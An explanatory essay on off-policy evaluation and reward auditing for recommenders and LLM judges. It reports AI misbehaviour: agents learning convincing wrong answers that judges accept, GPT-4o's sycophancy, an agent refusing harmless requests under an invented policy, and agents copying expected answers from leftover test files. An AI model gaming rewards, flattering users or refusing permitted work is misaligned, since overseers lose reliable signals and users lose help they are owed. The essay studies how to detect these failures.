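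In the example, suppose the old system picked A with 90% probability and B with 10% for every user. The new policy would show B 90% of the time.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 180 | 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | | 380 |

The estimate is 380/1,000, or 0.38, while the raw click rate in the log is 0.22. A direct calculation also gives 0.38, with 10% of displays at a 20% click rate and 90% at a 40% click rate.

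Schnabel and colleagues applied the same idea to ratings, dividing each visible error by the probability that the rating would be visible, called its propensity. The weighted estimates for their two flawed predictors averaged 0.102 and 0.026, which are the true values. They also trained a song recommender on ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, then tested it on ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting the training data cut the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. The true propensities for these ratings were unknown, so the researchers estimated them using a small random sample. Wrong propensities bring back some bias, but in their simulations, weighting with poor estimates never did worse than no weighting.

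### Overlap and variance

The formula requires overlap, meaning the old policy must sometimes have chosen whatever the new one would choose. If the old recommender had never shown B, the log would contain no evidence about B to reweight. A recommender's random exploration therefore also lets engineers evaluate other policies later.

The two policies can also overlap too little to give a precise estimate. In the example, the estimate of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.056 because it rests mostly on 100 displays of B. Running the new policy for 1,000 displays would give a standard error of about 0.015. Matching that precision with the old policy's log would take 13 times as many displays. If the old recommender had shown B with a probability of only 1%, each click on B would have a weight of 90, and one more click would raise the estimate by 0.09.

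Engineers can reduce this variance by capping the weights. With a cap of 6, the standard error in the example falls to 0.037, but the estimate falls to 0.26, far too low. A gentler method, self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of displays. Suppose the recommender had by chance shown B 120 times instead of 100, with the same click rates. The basic formula would then give 0.45, while self-normalisation would still give 0.38.

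Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts each item's click rate. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy, then uses the weighted log to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts 20% for A but underestimates B at 30%. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.29. In the log, B got 10 more clicks than the model predicted. Each of these extra clicks has a weight of 9, which adds 90/1,000 = 0.09 and brings the estimate to 0.38. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. The standard error here is about 0.045, a modest improvement. Schnabel and colleagues suggested doubly robust estimation as a possible refinement of their own method, citing 2011 work by Dudík, Langford and Li.

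A simpler refinement is to subtract a single constant from every result before weighting and add it back afterwards. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that minimises the variance. In simulated recommendation tasks, this gave lower errors than doubly robust and self-normalised estimates.

### YouTube's correction

The same weights can correct training as well as evaluation. YouTube's recommender chooses among millions of videos and learns from logs produced by its own earlier versions and several other recommenders. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) showed how such logs can bias training, using a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy favoured the worst items, showing the one-point item ten times as often as the ten-point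 item. Without correction, a new policy trained on the log chose each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so the best and worst items each got 4.5% of the choices. With the correction, the new policy learned to choose the best item every time.

On YouTube itself, the team could not record the propensities because it did not control all the recommenders that contributed to the log, and some of them were deterministic. It therefore trained an extra part of the network to estimate how often this mixture of recommenders would pick each video.

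In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions that came from outside the old model's top ranks. This is direct evidence that self-selected data had affected the uncorrected model, which kept suggesting videos partly because earlier models had suggested them. Users benefited only slightly, watching 0.53% more videos with no significant change in total viewing time. A further adjustment, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%.

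Variance mattered in practice too. When Chen, Beutel and colleagues raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They think the higher cap could let the model learn too much from a few logged choices that happened to do well.

### A correct estimate of a bad measure

Weighting corrects for which items the old system showed, but it doesn't change what the engineers measured. If B gets more clicks because its title is misleading, 0.38 is still the right estimate of the new policy's click rate, even though that policy is worse for users.

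In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model's replies had become insincere and excessively supportive. OpenAI's announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

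Before the company released the update, its internal evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which give the new model to some users and compare their responses with everyone else's. According to Interconnects, these tests measured how long people used the model and how they rated its replies. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Willison (2025), who quotes the company's account, thinks its biggest mistake was to rely on the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' concerns.

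A properly randomised A/B test needs no propensity weights, because it assigns users to models at random. The problem with this test was that it measured user ratings, and even a perfect estimate of how users would rate the new model's replies would have favoured the update.

### Changes in the user

The formula also doesn't account for how a new policy would change its users over time. In the log, people saw B in about one display out of ten. Under the new policy they would see it in nine out of ten, and they might get tired of it, or come to like it more, as the users in Jiang's model do. The log contains hardly anyone with that much exposure to B.

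In principle, engineers could weight whole histories instead of single choices by multiplying the ratios for every choice in a history. But a user who happened to see B five times in a row would then have a weight of 9⁵, or 59,049. Chen, Beutel and colleagues therefore weight only the current choice. This ignores differences in the states users would reach under the two policies, which introduces a small bias but lowers variance. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several steps, but it also leaves out how often users would reach a given state under each policy, which it describes as impossible to compute in practice.

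Some effects take longer than a session to appear. Bottou and colleagues note that too many irrelevant advertisements can teach people to ignore all of them or drive them to another search engine, while advertisers respond by changing their bids. Their method estimates these effects from logs, but only for small changes to a system that has already reached equilibrium. A short A/B test can also miss slow changes. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

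### Logs of an agent's answers

Some of this is easier with an agent. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so developers can calculate exactly how likely the old and new agents were to write a given answer. YouTube had to estimate the equivalent probabilities. Overlap also holds in theory, because a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero unless developers have set it to discard unlikely tokens.

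Developers can also change the evaluator after the fact by having other judges score a stored answer, as many times as they like. Developers of a recommender system can't go back and find out whether a user would have clicked on a different video last March. If a judge is adaptive, developers can score the same answers with saved copies of each version to see how its standard has changed.

Weighting is much harder for long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new agent is 1% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 1,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the ratio is about 1/23,000. One answer with a ratio of 21,000 would outweigh thousands of answers that both agents were equally likely to write, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on a few answers.

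Overlap can also hold in theory but fail in practice. In the experiment with reasoning judges, an agent learned to refuse harmless requests and cite an invented policy. The starting model could have written such an answer, but even a large log of that model's answers might contain none.

### Reweighting a judge between rounds

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used weighting to keep a judge accurate as the agent changes. Instead of collecting new labels, they reused the old ones, which compared pairs of answers from the starting model. After each round of training, they retrained the judge on these pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current agent was more likely to write. If *w* and *l* are the preferred and rejected answers, the weight is

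π(*w*)π(*l*) / (π₀(*w*)π₀(*l*))

where π₀ is the starting model and π the current agent. The judge is adaptive only in a limited sense, because the agent affects how much each old label counts but adds no new answers and no new labels.

A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters both supplied the labels and judged the results. Summaries of posts by an agent with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% after two rounds with the reweighted judge and 73.6% after three. Most of the other agents improved too, including one with 6.9 billion parameters, which went from 64.9% to 79.8%.

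Weighting may explain only a small part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty that keeps an agent close to a reference model, so that the reference moved forward after each round. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference forward while keeping the original judge reached 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the way from standard training to the full method.

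The weights were also almost equal because, to control the variance, they raised each ratio to the power of 0.001, which turns 21,000 into 1.01 and a trillion into 1.03. When they tried other powers, the success rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, which suggests that a single run is uncertain by a few points. A run that retrained the judge with equal weights and also moved the reference forward would show more clearly what the weighting contributed.

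They had to compromise because their bound on the judge's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled pairs. If the largest weight is 21,000 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires about 440 million times as many pairs. Gauthier and colleagues call this weighting complementary to their own foresight correction.

### Repeating the training with another reward

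A controlled rerun avoids these weights. Developers go back to the same starting model, change only the reward, train again and compare the two agents on questions with known answers. Each agent explores under its own reward, so the comparison includes strategies that no earlier log contains. It also includes the gradual effects of training, which rescoring old answers can't reveal.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) makes such a comparison with two small agents, of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Both were trained first on 2,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then on other problems with rewards from a judge. The eight judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and stayed frozen. Each judge received the problem and the agent's solution but not the right answer, and the reward was its estimated probability that the solution was correct.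 The study tested 12 combinations of agent and judge, with two to four runs each. In a control experiment, both agents were trained in the same way but with rewards based on the true answers.

The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps, for three Qwen2.5 judges and the control.

| Agent | Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
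| 0.5 billion | 1.5-billion judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | 3-billion judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7-billion judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5 billion | True answers | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5-billion judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 3-billion judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 7-billion judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5 billion | True answers | – | 61% → 65% |

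Every judge whose verdicts Wang recorded on these problems accepted more answers after training, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations. Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82.

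Without the control, the flat accuracy could mean either that the judges' rewards were misleading the agents or that the training was too short to improve them. Wang measured the control on 500 problems for greater precision. Training on true answers raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The same training could therefore improve this agent, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards.

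Training the smaller agent on true answers raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so Wang could not detect an improvement. The agent's flat accuracy under the 7-billion judge is therefore not evidence against that judge. The large falls under weaker judges are evidence against those judges, because accuracy hardly changed when the same agent trained on true answers. The control had only two runs per agent, and for the smaller agent they gave changes of −0.8 and +5.2 points, so a single rerun could have shown either a loss or a gain.

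The reruns also showed a misleading gain in accuracy. During training, agents' answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations, sometimes by more than 20 points, but those answers included random variation. When Wang had some of the agents give only their most likely answer, accuracy had barely changed. Training had mostly made them give their usual answer more often, and the same thing happened early in the runs with true answers.

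Wang also used a 3-billion-parameter judge from another family, Llama, to rescore wrong answers that the Qwen2.5 judges had accepted. The Llama judge seldom accepted errors that had passed the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but more often accepted those that had passed the two larger ones. Its low acceptance rate on the weakest judge's errors did not mean it could safely replace that judge. When the smaller agent trained against the Llama judge, it found errors that this judge accepted, and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 60% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 11%.

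### A frozen judge that matched the answer key

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a much better outcome, also with a frozen judge that never saw the right answers. The agent had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 100 steps on harder, competition-style mathematics. The comparison used one run per reward, and although five reruns would be ideal, the overall pattern was clear.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
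|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary verdicts from a 27-billion model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge built on the same model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward was a necessary control because earlier research had found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are uninformative. In this experiment the random reward produced no significant gain, so the improvement under the calibrated judge came from the information its scores carried about the answers.

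The average reward in this run never exceeded the agent's true accuracy, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out reward hacking. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and the judge gives correct answers 0.85 and wrong ones 0.20 on average. The overall average is then 0.655, and the average reward for wrong answers could rise to 0.35 before the overall average reached the true accuracy of 0.70. The comparison with the answer key is better evidence because it measures what the agent learned.

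Calibration is probably not the main reason the results differ from Wang's. Wang also adjusted each judge's probabilities to fit the agents' starting answers, and the judges still failed. In the second study, the 27-billion-parameter model's ordinary verdicts produced most of the gain, although their average stayed even further below the true accuracy. A more capable judge is a likelier explanation. Wang likewise found that the larger judge in each family was harder to fool, although judges of similar size from different families varied widely. The studies also used different problems, and the second trained for fewer steps and applied a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

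The good result weakened when the agent trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed before. The judge then gave the agent's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while their true accuracy was 0.17. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9–10%, so the agent does not seem to have learned to exploit the judge. The judge had become overconfident on harder problems. The agent scored 74.1% on the test, compared with 75.3% after training on the answer key, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

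### Reruns with an adaptive judge

Rerunning training takes a lot of compute for a large model, so developers may prefer to test a reward on a small model or for a short time. Both shortcuts can mislead. In Wang's experiment, the weakest judges began to fail badly within about 20 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 45 to 50, so a 20-step trial would have made the larger judge look safe. A small agent may also be unable to find strategies that a larger one would.

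Both of these studies froze their judges, so neither measures the loop that most resembles a recommender's. A rerun could measure it by training three copies of the same agent. The first would train against a frozen judge, the second against a judge that developers update on that agent's answers, and the third against a judge that they update equally often on a separately trained agent's answers. Both updated judges would need labels from the same source. If only the second agent's true accuracy fell behind, the cause would be its influence on its judge rather than the updating itself.

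## External audits: evidence the loop does not control

Developers can run all the comparisons in the previous section themselves, on questions they choose, without showing anyone the results. An external audit adds people or evidence that the training loop does not control, and it can easily add one without the other. If a company hires an outside firm to check its agent but gives the firm only the training judge's scores, every mistake the judge made will end up in the firm's report. If a developer tests its own agent against an answer key that played no part in training, it has independent evidence but still decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

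Outsiders who study recommenders are already independent of the platform. They have more trouble getting evidence, because the platform holds the logs.

### Automated accounts on YouTube

Some external audits imitate users. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 bot accounts in six political groups, from far left to far right, and recorded what YouTube recommended after each video a bot watched. This method shows what the platform offers an account with a given history, but not what a real person with that history would have watched without the recommendations.

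In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) added a comparison with real viewers. They took 125 viewing histories from a representative US panel of desktop users, deliberately choosing many with heavy far-right viewing, which is rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule, choosing the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

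The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The estimated gap started at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, and it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60. Forty such videos add roughly 0.08 to 0.12 to the gap, or at least one standard deviation across videos (0.08).

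In another test, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a moderate one. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a moderate user's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

This is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm was not steering people towards extreme videos in early 2023, when the bots ran. It can't rule out that the algorithm did so before YouTube changed it in 2019. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the viewing histories left out viewing on mobile phones, and every video got the same political score as the rest of its channel.

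A deeper limitation is that a bot has no tastes for YouTube to change, so the method can detect a filter bubble, as Jiang and colleagues define it, but not an echo chamber. The real people weren't free of the algorithm's influence either. They had been using YouTube, perhaps for years, and some of the videos in their histories probably came from its recommendations.

Bots also reveal little about the reward behind a ranking. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) found a Republican skew in what TikTok showed its bots. To check whether popularity could explain the skew, the study modelled what the bots would have seen if TikTok had ranked videos by public metrics such as views, likes, comments and shares. But those metrics leave out watch time, which TikTok's algorithm was reportedly predicting in 2021.

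### Asking users what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to auditing the reward itself. In February 2023, they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

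| Ranked feed compared with newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users wanted the political tweets it selected less than those a chronological feed would have shown them. That looks like reward hacking, although the time spent was measured across the whole feed and the lower ratings apply only to political tweets.

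People's stated preferences are also a proxy. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform that trained on these ratings might therefore show people less of what the other side thinks.

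The survey captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison feed also included accounts that people had found through the ranking.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for which part of the reward might cause such a mismatch. They asked 715 X users to state their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the correlation between their values and those X's ranking promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

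Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched the user's values, but replies didn't. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was −0.07. People may reply to a post because it annoys them, and Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which angry replies bring users more posts like the ones that provoked them.

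The researchers have not tested that explanation causally, and the evidence on replies is thin. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies to labelled posts, from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, their share of engagement overall, there were only about 65. Still, an audit of a reward should look for findings like this, because it identifies a particular input and a way to test it. X could lower the weight on replies for some users and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

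### Changing the feed from outside

Outsiders can also run randomised experiments on a live feed without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a browser extension intercepted X's feed and reordered it before the user saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

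The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days. For the next week, it pushed hostile posts further down for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 points warmer than their controls (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended 2.48 points colder than theirs (95% interval −4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported changes in anger and sadness, which had faded by the final survey. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts.

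This is compatible with the null result Guess and colleagues got from chronological feeds, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, while the extension targeted one kind of post.

Piccardi and colleagues studied only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, and they measured the effects a day after the experiment ended. Their extension changed what people saw after X had ranked it, while X went on training its recommender as before. An outsider can therefore use this method to test how a different feed affects people, but cannot use it to test how the recommender would change if it were trained on a different reward.

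### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal route to better evidence. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommenders. They must also pay an independent firm for a yearly audit of whether they have met their duties under the Act. The firm can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters during the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result.

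The Act also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, and to give internal data to researchers vetted by a national regulator for research on risks such as harm to elections or children. The detailed rules for internal data took effect on October 29, 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

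Researchers have had a way to get internal data for only about a year, and none of the studies above used it. Those studies all concern American users, and their data came from bots, panels and browser extensions.

The yearly audits check whether a platform has met its legal duties, not its reward. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its recommender, which could reveal what the recommender maximises but not whether users value it. A vetted researcher could get closer to finding that out by requesting the surveys that platforms already run about individual posts and comparing users' answers with the predicted engagement for the same posts.

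### A hidden answer key

Auditing a judge can be much easier, because anyone with the agent's answers and an answer key can compare them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou compares each final answer with a key that the judge never sees and that never affects training. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor.

In the main experiment, a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, was both agent and judge, so the judge was adaptive. It wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without an answer key. It then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process once.

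Over three runs, each tested on 1,319 problems, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

An adaptive judge could produce this result by becoming more lenient. Zhou therefore had a frozen copy of the original judge score the model's wrong answers to 128 of the test problems. The frozen judge accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. When the same model trained on the answer key instead, the gap hardly changed.

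### How large the gap can get

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. The pass rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, so

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

In one run, the agent answered correctly about 20% of the time after training. The judge accepted about 91% of its wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of its correct ones, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy was about 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.035, or 0.72.

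The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, because a pass rate can't be higher than 1. No experiment could break this bound, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment does test how close training gets to the bound. Averaged over the three runs, the gap was 0.735 out of a possible 0.791.

That limit was so high because Zhou had suppressed the agent's reasoning by requiring a short answer in a fixed format. When the same model could reason at length on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.086. On a set of factual questions where the model started out 89% truthful, the judge was slightly too strict and no gap appeared.

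This failure therefore poses little risk to developers whose agents already answer nearly everything correctly. But developers often use reinforcement learning to teach an agent things it can't yet do, and the limit is high for those tasks. Zhou also found a gap without suppressing any reasoning, on programming problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 30% of the time. The test involved no training. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a frozen copy of it picked the one it rated highest. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

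The failure doesn't happen every time. When a larger model, Gemma, filled both roles on the mathematics problems, its pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who tried a judge in a single run and saw no inflation could have been lucky.

### Why more judges are not more independence

One response is to ask several judges and accept an answer only if they all agree. Zhou tried this with models from three companies. The table shows how many of the agent's wrong answers each judge accepted in one run. Apart from Qwen3-4B, which was also the agent, the judges played no part in training.

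| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three agree | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B, tested separately | 57% | 77% |

After training, Llama alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers and the panel accepted 55%, so the other two judges caught almost nothing that Llama had missed. This was the most favourable of the three runs. The panel accepted 65% on average across all three.

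Independent judges would do better because they would make different mistakes, whereas these judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of an agent's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Here the figure is 36.5%, because the same answers tend to fool all of them. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, it rises to 73%.

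Making the panel's agreement the training reward doesn't help, because the agent then learns to produce wrong answers that all three judges accept. When Zhou tried it, the share of wrong answers that won unanimous approval rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, even when an outside firm supplies one of them by bringing its own language model. If that model judges by appearances, it may well miss the same errors.

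### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge worked. Telling it to work out the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's reduced false acceptances to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the agent's answer throughout. Hiding the agent's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well.

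If the judge solves the problem independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Auditors can easily compare the two rates. If a judge gets 93% of problems right on its own but accepts 72% of wrong answers, the agent's answer must be influencing its verdicts.

Zhou attributes the whole improvement to answering first, but the instruction that worked also had a stricter rule for passing. The agent's answer passed only if it matched the judge's, whereas the instruction that failed let the judge choose any score. Some of the improvement may have come from the stricter rule.

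The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming task, making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The method also limits what an agent can learn, because a correct answer gets no reward if the judge's own answer is wrong.

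Checking outputs against a known answer also requires that one exist, and an essay or a conversation has none. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts how human-like a chatbot's replies were, and the experts agreed unanimously on only about half of them. The researchers rewrote a judge's scoring guide until its verdicts matched people's on the replies where the experts agreed. For the other replies, they required only verdicts that a reasonable person might give. They haven't used this judge to train an agent, so nobody knows how reliable its verdicts would be if an agent tried to exploit them. Auditors of open-ended answers face the same disagreement among experts, which makes a single human label an unreliable check.

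### When the independent evidence is wrong

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of automated optimisation at a company that reviews contracts and code. To improve its agents, the system rewrote their instructions without changing any model's weights, and kept the versions that scored best. For much of the work, a language-model judge gave the score.

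In one set of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% by copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. A faulty case revealed the cheating. The agents passed it by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases in tests, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

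Another failure came from errors in the hidden answers. A fault in the software that loaded human reviewers' decisions had recorded some violations as acceptable. One agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the system marked the report wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse. This happened even though the labels were out of the agent's reach, as an anchor should be.

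Auditors therefore need to check the answer key as well as the judge, especially where a capable agent and the key disagree. In the code-quality tests, experts scored only 15 of the 54 software projects. A model tuned to agree with those experts scored the other 39, so agreement with the "human" standard mostly measured agreement with that model.

Wahi's remedy is to let simple automatic checks overrule the language model that approves changes. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those lowered performance after the language model approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

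This is one engineer's account of private systems, mostly with fewer than 20 cases per test and one run for each result. It shows that these failures happen in real work, but not how often.

### Whether anyone audits the reward

In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

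METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public report would have had no reason to make that correction, so METR's access mattered as well as its independence. But METR was still reviewing a report that Anthropic had written about itself.

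None of those conclusions measures the reward. A company could have a low risk of catastrophe and still train its agents on a judge that accepts most wrong answers. Good monitoring of a finished model also wouldn't reveal how the judge behaved during training.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). No audits have taken place yet, so it is unclear whether auditors will examine training rewards. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety procedures could easily leave them out.

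Only a few of the studies described here compare a reward with something independent of it. Milli and colleagues did so for Twitter's ranking, and Epstein and colleagues for X's. Zhou did so for a judge, in an experiment designed to make the comparison. The institutions with legal powers or privileged access have so far looked mainly at legal duties, risks and safeguards.

Auditing a judge need not take much work. An auditor would need the agent's answers from several stages of training, the judge's score for each, saved copies of the judge if it was adaptive, and new labels from people or a reliable program. The highest-scoring answers matter most. If people check a random sample of 300 of these and find no bad ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. In Zhou's experiment, checking ten would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

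### When the audit becomes part of the loop

All of these methods face the same objection. If developers change their training in response to an audit, the audit influences the next agent, and over time the agent may learn to satisfy the auditor. Developers could avoid this by not acting on audits, but then the audits would be useless.

Even cautious use of the results can mislead. Suppose a company trains ten agents, each of which would answer half of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 100 hidden questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of 5 points. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 58% on average, and the company may release that agent believing it is better than the others. On new questions it would score about 50%. Picking the agent with the highest score tends to overestimate its ability, even when nobody has leaked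 the questions or trained on them.

Wahi saw a larger effect when the system tuned a judge's instructions on 15 software projects. The judge matched the reference scores 80% of the time on those projects, but only 52% on all 54.

The objection is weaker when the agent can't change what counts as correct. The answer to a mathematics problem stays the same however often developers use it in training. An agent may memorise the problems in an audit, but testing it on new problems will reveal this. In a similar test, Zhou rewarded the agent using the judge that solves each problem without seeing the agent's answer. Over two rounds of training, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The judge still worked as part of the loop, although Zhou could only know this because a separate answer key stayed outside the loop.

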